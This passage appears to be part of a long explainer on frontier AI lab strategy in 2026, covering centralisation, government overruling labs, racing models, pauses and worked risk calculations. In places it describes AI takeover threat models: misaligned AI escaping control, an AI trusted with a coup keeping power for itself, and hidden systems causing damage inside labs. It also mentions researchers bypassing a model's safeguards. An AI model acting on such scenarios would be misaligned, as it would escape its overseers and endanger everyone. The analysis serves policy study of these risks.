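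The effect on power is clearer. With one project, fewer independent experts could uncover a hidden loyalty. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor could take its customers, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since officials would have only one lab to deal with instead of several. Its founders could build in checks and balances, or let many companies sell access to its models, but a project with that much power could abandon these policies more easily than one of several competing labs could end competition.

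Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and says that anyone very confident it would be good "shouldn't be". A supporter of a single project could answer that several projects mean several chances of disaster. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether the labs would fail independently. If each of three labs had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if their chances were independent, and 10% if they always failed or succeeded together. The labs' chances aren't independent, because they use similar methods and may all fail for the same reason.

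*Who Can Say No?* (2026) favors a "polycentric" system, in which several partly independent centers of control watch one another. These would include the labs and the large investment funds that own shares in both AI companies and their customers. A lab could begin by publishing who inside it can stop a dangerous decision, which would let the public hold it to its word without helping competitors build better models. Publishing this wouldn't bind anyone by itself, but it would at least show whether a leading lab's restraint depended on one person.

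Several governments could instead run a project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option, though Forethought calls the work unfinished and doesn't plan to continue most of it. No single president or chief executive would control such a project. It could still exclude everyone else, and its members would need a way to stop any one of them from taking it over.

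For someone choosing between two labs, this debate mainly affects how long a lead to hope for. Forethought's reasoning favors a careful leader with rivals close enough to examine its systems and offer customers an alternative. That was roughly the situation in November 2026, and it left Anthropic with very little lead to use for safety work.

### When the government overrules the lab

A lab's restraint protects people only while the lab controls its models. In 2026, the Pentagon fought with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, mainly over prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. National Review's *Mis Anthropic* (2026) places these issues in a wider constitutional debate. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* presents the Pentagon's demands as the kind that AI safety researchers had long feared governments would make. Its author discloses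 that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

The dispute is some of the best evidence that a lab worried about accidents may also try to limit how powerful people use its AI. Amodei lists it among the choices that cost Anthropic commercially. A company that cared only about preventing accidents could have accepted any use that didn't make the model malfunction.

It also raises the question of who should decide. Voters elect the government and can replace it, while very few people chose Anthropic's board. Someone who fears private power might want the government to win such disputes, but someone who fears mass surveillance might be glad that a company said no. Both fears are reasonable, because either side could use powerful AI to escape the other's control.

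The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June showed how quickly the government could act. The Stimson Center notes that Washington's shift toward stricter AI policy, marked by an executive order ten days earlier, came soon after the clash over military use. It worries that officials could use safety rules to punish companies that don't comply. The officials behind the June order were responding to a real report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so none of this proves a political motive. But a rule that lets officials withdraw unsafe models can also let them withdraw models from uncooperative companies. Other countries saw that they could lose access without notice, which may push some toward Chinese AI.

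Early access gives officials another kind of power. By the center's account, the executive order of June 2 provides for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. During the screening, the government and the lab may both have a model that nobody else can use. When the top labs are only weeks apart, that period is a large part of the lead. Outside testing before release is still valuable, since the alternative is relying on the lab's own judgment of its model.

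If a government took over the leading lab entirely, it would matter less whether the company had been careful or careless. Officials would decide how to use the AI either way, though they would still depend on the lab's engineers to keep it under control.

### Adding power seizure to the worked example

The worked example so far has a 37.1% risk of catastrophe if the careful lab is first and 50.3% if the other lab is, leaving out power seizure. Suppose now that, if AI stays under control, there is a 5% chance of a power seizure with the careful lab in front and an 8% chance with the other. These numbers are invented as well. For simplicity, a seizure can happen only if no other catastrophe has come first, so:

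total risk = earlier risk + (1 − earlier risk) × chance of seizure

| | Careful lab first | Other lab first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without power seizure | 37.1% | 50.3% |
| Chance that AI stays under control | 62.9% | 49.7% |
| Chance of seizure in that case | 5% | 8% |
| Risk added by seizure | 3.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Total risk | 40.2% | 54.3% |

The careful lab's advantage grows slightly, from 13.2 points to 14.0. It would disappear if the careful lab's chance of seizure were about 27%, the solution to 0.371 + 0.629*x* = 0.543. The careful lab would then have to be more than three times as likely as its rival to seize power, or to let someone else do so with its AI.

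If each lab had an 8% chance of seizing power once it was able to, seizure would add 5.0 percentage points to the careful lab's risk and 4.0 to its rival's. The careful lab's increase is larger because it would keep its AI under control more often, and so would more often be able to seize power. This is a simple example of the dilemma that *Misalignment or misuse?* describes.

The 27% figure depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Someone who gives the easy case a 95% chance and the middling case 5% would put the risk without seizure at 2.9% for the careful lab and 6.3% for the other. If the rival's chance of seizure stayed at 8%, the careful lab's would have to reach only about 11%, rather than 27%, to cancel its advantage. So the easier people think alignment is, the more weight they should give to how a lab would use its power, relative to its reputation for preventing accidents.

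The possibility of the government taking over the lab changes the result less. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a takeover, after which the chance of a seizure of power is 10% for either lab. The average chance of a seizure then rises to 7.5% for the careful lab and 9% for the other. The gap in total risk is 13.0 points, nearly all of it from loss of control and misuse.

### Is a human takeover as bad as an AI takeover?

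All these totals count a power seizure as being as bad as loss of control. If a seizure is half as bad, the careful lab's chance of one would have to reach about 48% to cancel its advantage. If it is twice as bad, about 17% would be enough.

A human seizing power might be less bad than a misaligned AI doing so, because a human ruler would probably keep people alive and share some of their values. A misaligned AI might have goals that leave no place for people. A dictator's subjects might also recover their freedom one day, as many have before. That is less likely if AI systems guard the regime, because they need not grow old, tired or ashamed of their orders.

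Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, since people often fall far short of them. Someone willing to seize a country may also be unusually ruthless, and a cruel ruler could make people suffer in ways that an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that the comparison should consider the AIs that would take over, rather than the average AI. People's values vary fairly little, but nobody knows what an AI's values will be. Suppose that nine out of ten possible AI systems would create a future worth 8 out of 10, and the tenth would create one worth 0. The average is 7.2, which may well be better than the average person would manage. But if only the tenth kind would take over, an AI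 takeover is worth 0, and even a fairly bad human ruler, worth 3, would be preferable. Another commenter recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had also concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

An attempted human takeover could end in loss of control to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with the means of seizing power, and couldn't easily ask other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. A leader's ambitions could therefore be dangerous even to someone who would rather live under a dictator than under a misaligned AI.

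## Does keeping a careful lab ahead speed up the race?

The worked example compares two worlds in which powerful AI arrives on the same date. But people who try to bring about the safer world by working for the careful lab, investing in it or buying its products may change that date. Amodei writes that the leading company can "pull others upward with more force", but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. He calls this "a real tension" and says Anthropic has tried to manage it for six years. He says the company has made many mistakes, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

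To judge that record, we would have to compare how much safer a careful leader makes its rivals with how much it speeds them up. Nobody has measured either effect, and the evidence on both is thin.

### How a leader might pull others up

In his November essay, Amodei uses recruitment as his main example of how he thinks the race to the top works. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice there. When one of them accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice.

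He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Published research can also help, because a rival can adopt a safety technique without inventing it. Detailed risk reports let the public see what to demand of every lab. A company that already follows a rule can show legislators that the rule is workable, which makes it harder for competitors to say otherwise.

Most of this doesn't require the careful lab to be in front. A published technique works equally well whoever published it. Recruitment probably does depend on how capable a lab's models are, since researchers want to work on the best ones, but a lab in second place can still attract good candidates. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

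Mowshowitz uses that admission against him. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both races. He doesn't think this is worth doing when Anthropic's idea of the top is still far from adequate, especially since the company could improve other labs' practices from second place. He also worries, to a lesser extent, that people who want a job at Anthropic have to seem like a good fit and so may praise a practice they don't much care about, giving the companies they turn down a false idea of what researchers want.

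### What rivals have copied

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which prompted OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own, is the oldest and still the best example of a careful lab influencing its competitors. Anthropic had this influence while it was behind, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model at the time.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced it is allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". But both companies signed a White House accord that month calling for independent audits, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

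Weaker standards can spread too. Anthropic's main rivals have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, though some may have done so before Anthropic.

### How a leader might speed everyone up

Zarkesh, the former Anthropic researcher, thinks the company has "significantly accelerated the AI race". It has itself advanced the frontier, and Chinese developers have been able to progress faster by training on its models' answers. It has also pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, similarly blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models.

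The field has clearly sped up, but it is less clear that competition with Anthropic is the reason. On November 22, OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 base models (models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants) it had trained since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

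The pace changed in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI can't have been reacting to that announcement. It may have been reacting to Anthropic's earlier models, or its own AI may have begun to speed up its research. AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's research. METR evaluated the company for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores on one index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI's contributions to the research were a large part of the reason, according to 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese article about Zarkesh's letter. If AI assistance explains most of the acceleration at both labs, much of it would have happened even if neither lab had been trying to catch up with a leader.

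A careful leader could also try to offset the speed it adds to the race by slowing itself down. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and has postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland reports modeling by the AI Futures Project that suggests neither step causes much delay. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The postponed training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. So if pressure from Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by even a couple of months, these steps offset only part of that.

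### Distrust between the labs

Zarkesh also argues in the letter that Anthropic's belief in its own goodness distorts how it sees its rivals. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification would be weaker if OpenAI turned out to be sincere about safety, so people at Anthropic have an incentive to think badly of OpenAI. They then see a competitor's safety measure as a competitive move.

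As other labs came to share many of Anthropic's concerns, Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work at Anthropic had made the world worse. For someone in that position, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh recognized the extent of this bias only after leaving and talking to people at other labs.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are the letter's main example. Labs guard such numbers closely because competitors can use them to see how fast a company's base models are improving. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them as a possible basis for shared limits, without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". Amodei praised it in one sentence of his November 30 essay but didn't say there whether Anthropic would publish its own figures.

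Zarkesh doesn't claim that OpenAI's motives were pure. OpenAI may well have proposed this measure because it would suit OpenAI, and there are reasonable objections to any measure the labs might choose. But Anthropic may find it hard to tell its reasonable objections from those motivated by competition. According to 新浪科技, Zarkesh also criticized Altman and Brockman's essay, published the same day as Amodei's, for ignoring Anthropic's proposals and recent sacrifices.

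Rivals have grounds for suspicion too. Altman and Musk responded favorably to Amodei's call in September for slower progress, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current position would suit the leader. A lab that suspects a competitor's motives is less likely to follow its example, as a race to the top requires. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's safety standards may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation.

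The closest thing to a reply came on December 4, three days after Zarkesh last updated the letter, when Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was answering Pachocki rather than Zarkesh, and said he was "responding in kind" to a valuable contribution. He also objected that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

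Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure within 12 days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can't take OpenAI's safety moves seriously. Public criticism may have helped, since the letter was already circulating. The exchange was also a small race to the top, in which OpenAI went first and Anthropic followed.

### Why labs race when they share the danger

Labs might hurry even if everyone in them judged their rivals accurately. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model from November 2026. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lab with a lead can be careful without falling behind. In Gan's model, the labs start level, and he describes what they do to get ahead.

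The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more gets it to the end sooner, but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning that leadership. In the main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins it 55% of the time, instead of a third.

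Suppose one of three level labs considers taking a month longer. It would lose in two ways:

- **Waiting:** money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less.
- **Worse odds:** its chance of the prize falls by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize is half of what the lab expects to earn, so this costs it 2.5%.

The lab gains because slower progress is safer. Let *V* be the reduction in danger if the whole industry took a month longer. A lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of that, or *V*/3. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. In general, with *N* labs, the condition is:

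*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly cost of waiting (0.0025), *κ* is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). A rule that slows every lab equally doesn't change any lab's odds, and it removes all of the danger instead of a third of it. The labs as a group would accept that delay if *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25%, while the threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

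Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). When the probability is 75%, a reduction of 8.25% in these units lowers it to about 73%. So a racing lab won't slow down unless a month's delay across the industry would reduce the risk by at least that much. These are the main results:

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
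|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of real labs or real risks. The 75% chance that three racing labs cause a catastrophe is one of these assumptions, not a result of the model. Gan took that figure and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and set *κ* to produce that split. The model shows how the risk changes when other conditions change. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still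 lowers it to about 4%, but the improvement is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

The prize's share of the problem depends on how it is measured. Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, instead of a third of it, competition for the prize would account for only 39% of the gap. The two causes make each other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take large risks even for a modest prize.

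This supports part of Zarkesh's argument. Gan's prize is commercial, but a lab that thinks the world's safety depends on its lead has another reason to want to win, which has much the same effect as a bigger prize. If the prize made up three quarters of the industry's value instead of half, all three labs would spend 95% of their computing power on capability, and the risk would be 81%. If it made up a quarter, they would spend about 8%, and the risk would be 49%.

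In the model, the race to the top would also help less than one might expect. Suppose that better methods spread through the industry and make safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer models make speed less dangerous, so the labs raise their spending on capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. This nine-point reduction, instead of twelve, is still a substantial benefit.

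### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan also holds one of the three labs to a slower pace and lets the other two respond. The final column compares the resulting reduction in risk with the reduction that would come from holding all three labs to that pace.

| Restrained lab's spending on capability | Rivals' spending | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit |
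|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even when one lab almost stops, the risk falls by 18 points instead of 69. That reduction is worth having, but the lab must give up nearly all hope of winning to achieve it. Its rivals slow down a little because each now has nearly a one-in-two chance of the prize, which makes an extra month's head start worth about a tenth less to them. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, modest restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up instead.

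Like Lifland's figures, these suggest that one lab can't slow the field much alone, but the two sets aren't fully independent because Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan also treats the labs as identical, so the model leaves out the main reason for backing a careful lab, which is that it would be safer than its rivals at the same pace. The model also can't test Plan C, because each lab chooses one level of spending for the whole race and can't sprint first and stop later.

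### Does another lab make the race faster?

In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. Gan assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given pace, so the whole 22-point increase comes from extra haste. A newly founded careful lab would have to be a good deal safer than the others, or improve them considerably, to make up for the haste it caused.

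If each new lab brings its own danger, labs don't necessarily speed up as more join the race, because the prize is worth less to each lab when more compete for it. But total risk still rose with each added lab in every case Gan tried, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that more competitors mean more haste. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts more of it toward speed. This is more like splitting up an existing company than founding a new one, which is closer to Gan's model, where each new lab arrives with its own computing power. Anthropic's history has elements of both, because its founders took their expertise from OpenAI and then raised money for their own chips. Since both models lead to the same conclusion, it doesn't matter much here which fits better.

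Neither result implies that closing Anthropic now would slow the race by much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would remain, along with the Chinese developers. In Gan's main scenario, going from five labs to four changes nothing, because they are already racing as fast as they can. A careful founder would therefore bear more responsibility for speeding up the race in a field of two labs than in a field of five.

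### Adding haste to the worked example

With power seizure included, the total risk in the worked example is 40.2% if the careful lab is first and 54.3% if the other lab is, a difference of 14.0 percentage points before rounding. But people can only change each lab's odds of being first.

Suppose that backing the careful lab, with money, talent or friendly laws, raises its chance of being first from 40% to 60%. The overall risk then falls from about 48.7% to 45.9%. The improvement is the 20-point change in the odds multiplied by the 14.0-point difference between the labs:

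0.20 × 14.0 = 2.8 percentage points

If that backing also speeds up the race, and the extra haste adds more than 2.8 points of risk, the world is worse off even though the careful lab is more likely to win.

Suppose each month of research before powerful AI arrives moves one percentage point of probability from the very hard case to the middling one. That rate is invented, like the other numbers. If the careful lab is 60% likely to win, each month of research lost adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Backing the careful lab would then do net harm if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about four and a half months.

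The limit is much lower for people who think the careful lab has little advantage. For someone who shares the outlook of Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference between the labs was 3.4 points before counting power seizure, so the same change in the odds is worth 0.7 points. They might expect to lose about that much from a few weeks of haste. For someone confident that the problem is hard but solvable, the difference was 24.4 points, so the change is worth 4.9.

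The race to the top also affects the calculation, because it makes the rival lab safer if that lab wins. Suppose the careful lab's example moves its rival a third of the way to its own level, lowering the rival's risk by 4.7 points. If the careful lab's chance of winning stays at 40%, the overall risk falls by 0.6 × 4.7 = 2.8 points, the same reduction as from raising that chance to 60% alone. If both happen, the overall risk falls by 4.7 points, so backing the careful lab can cause correspondingly more haste before it does net harm. But the careful lab could influence its rival from second place, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in 2023, and it would then have less reason to hurry.

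## Could restraint among rivals do better than a careful winner?

The worked example assumes that two labs race and one wins. The total risk is 40.2% if the careful lab comes first and 54.3% if the other does, but it might be lower than either figure if neither lab hurried. Gan's model supports this possibility. Risk fell by 18 percentage points when one lab nearly stopped, and by 69 when all three labs followed a common rule. Most people in this debate would prefer mutual restraint to a careful winner, but they disagree about how likely restraint is and what a careful lab should do in the meantime.

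### A pause and a fallback

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, uses the name for one particular international effort, but Mowshowitz explains that Alexander uses it for any plan that works toward a worldwide pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Alexander's blog, a supporter points out that companies in both the United States and China would slow the training of new AIs while people kept using existing ones. The opponent keeps answering as though only the United States would stop. The supporter accepts that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and secretly cheat.

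Alexander wants a fallback because he thinks Plan A, a global pause, probably won't happen. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander expects Plan C to have worked in a large share of the futures that turn out well. A pause requires public awareness, politicians who understand the danger, and technology to check that everyone has stopped, while Plan C requires companies that take alignment seriously.

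He objects that SURA sacrifices Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. It calls for careful companies to stop alone, worried employees to quit, including those who work on alignment, and worried countries to restrict AI even if others won't. If the global pause still doesn't happen, the labs that ignored these calls will be in the lead.

The two sides would have to settle how much a campaign for a global pause would raise the chance of one, and how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe if no pause happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a pause is 20%, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall risk is then 41%. A campaign that raised the chance of a pause to 25% would lower the overall risk to 38.75% if it had no other effect. But if it also drove so many careful people out of the leading labs that the risk without a pause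 rose to 53%, the overall risk would be back at 41%. If the campaign raised the chance of a pause by only one percentage point, an increase of a little over half a point in the risk without a pause would cancel the benefit.

### Four replies to Alexander

Irving thinks Alexander attacked a strawman and admitted it deep in his own post. Irving's one-company pause ends if nobody follows, and the lab keeps its staff, so most of the harm to Plan C never happens. He also disputes that a pact among careful labs would be easier to arrange. To keep a promise like "we will stop if you do", a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. By contrast, a company can define a halt to its own training runs in terms of its existing teams.

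The difficulty returns when the lab has to decide whether to start again. A rival might cut its training by half, or announce a pause that nobody can check, and the first lab would have to judge whether that was enough. Even a short pause also loses a lab significant ground when the leaders are so close. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay did not test Irving's idea, since Anthropic carried on with its other research and justified the delay as a way of meeting a higher standard of its own.

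Mowshowitz accepts that a fallback is necessary and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that most calls to stop would damage the fallback. He thinks extreme calls could, and expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear. He also thinks people who quit a major lab and raise the alarm clearly get attention. Coxon's resignation is a fair example, because it came before a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. A company whose customers and regulators have heard that question will find it harder to break a promise to stop.

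Alexander's best answer is that the employees most likely to resign over safety are also the ones most likely to argue for stopping when the dangerous moment comes, and their replacements may care less. Whether a worried employee does more good by resigning publicly or by staying probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who quits slows the race slightly, while the head of an alignment team who quits leaves a gap in the work that Plan C depends on.

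Vitalik Buterin's objection is more moral than tactical. He tests a rule by asking whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. He also argues from Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised reasoned debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of that ideal. He compares it to a boastful post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds that, despite the difference in tone, the basic plan in both is for the good side to accelerate before the bad side catches up.

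Every rival can adopt the rule that the good lab should hurry. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with founders who thought they should be the ones to hold powerful AI, so all three would hurry. Tan's "saviour premium" is a mathematical version of the same problem. If every lab instead followed the rule "stop if the others will stop", and could see what the others were doing, they would all stop.

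In a reply that Pace quotes at length, Alexander says he already puts bargaining first. He rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, people should pressure whichever side they consider better into surrendering. A defender could add that the rule needn't rest on a lab's opinion of itself, because outsiders can judge which lab is more careful. That argument works for Anthropic against xAI but less well for Anthropic against OpenAI, since both received a D+ for existential safety from experts in the *AI Safety Index*.

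Alexander supports his case with analogies. He thinks both American parties are full of bad people, but he votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he doesn't want any country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, to avoid leaving it to bad people.

Pace thinks these comparisons leave out that the careful side is building the same dangerous thing. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had foiled the cartels' plot should reward the citizens or punish them too. In another alternative, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One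 country is stockpiling them to threaten everyone else, and another starts its own stockpile so it can make the threat first.

Pace's nuclear example fits AI better than Alexander's in one respect. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't make human extinction more likely by joining the army, whereas another frontier lab may add to the danger for everyone, including the people it hopes to protect. But Pace asks what the second group should do once somebody has stopped the worse one, when it no longer has that excuse. Alexander asks what to do while the cartels are still winning and the government is doing nothing. Pace's examples are therefore more useful as advice to a government, which can stop both labs, than to a lab that can stop only itself.

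### Two firms and a safety threshold

Labs might restrain themselves without government intervention if they feared a disaster enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would do so.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and society's preparations advance at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than full speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability they can handle at a given time. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes beyond it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means always going at full speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold by moving at speed *g*.

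A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms' behavior depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

- lower cutoff: (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)
- upper cutoff: (1 − *g*)*α*

In an invented example, *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, time is in years, and the danger is the same everywhere beyond the threshold. If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 40 − 20 = 20% a year. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 10%. Pacing together lowers each firm's growth by 10 percentage points, so it is worth it only if it removes a danger of at least 0.10 a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses half of its own 40%, or 20 percentage points. Until the danger passes 0.20, always racing is therefore a sensible reply to a rival that always races.

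| Danger per year beyond the threshold | Chance of disaster in a year | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 9.5% | Race |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 9.5% to 18% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.20 | Above 18% | Pace, unless they are already too far past the threshold |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. The firms can hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then lose less growth by keeping pace with it. If *g* were 0.75 instead of 0.5, both cutoffs would fall by half.

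If one firm starts ahead and both follow the pacing strategy, the follower goes at full speed until it draws level. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. The leader waits, sometimes after racing a little further. Once they are level, both hold back until safety catches up, and then they advance together. The leader uses up its whole lead, as it would under Plan C, but here the follower also stops once it has caught up.

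This restraint can fail if the firms start too late. Models already beyond the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait means years of danger without any growth. Suppose the danger is 0.30 a year, well into the range where firms should pace, and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety research if it needed less than about 2.8 years to catch up, and would race if it needed longer.

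Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone responds. With the invented figures and a danger of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, pacing fails once the delay between building and deploying exceeds about eight months. With a danger of 0.15, pacing could survive a delay of about four years. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, which would be short enough for pacing to hold in either case.

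But in the model, a hidden AI system is harmless and unprofitable until it is deployed. A lab that uses an unreleased system to automate its own research gains speed immediately, and a misaligned system could do its worst damage inside the lab, before release. So secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than these figures suggest. Fudenberg and Koh think outside evaluators working inside each lab could help by showing its rivals what it has built.

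The two firms in the model also agree about how dangerous AI is, while real labs disagree. If the true danger is 0.30 but one firm believes it is 0.05, that firm will race. Its rival may still gain by slowing down briefly while ahead, but not by waiting for a competitor that will never slow down too. The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because its firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else, they would hold back at lower levels of danger.

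### What the labs have asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most visible request for restraint. The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field, but left open whether or when to use them. In comments published with the letter, Sutskever said he wants those tools ready before anyone needs them, and Shengjia Zhao warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

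By August, the leading labs had gone unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to do so. The White House planned to vet frontier models before release, and other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test models across the industry.

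Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models are a far better subject, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
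2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic could take the first step alone but would need others for the second. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

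In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and accept embedded evaluators. Officials could block a model's release, or even its internal training and use. He also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Finally, models couldn't pass certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

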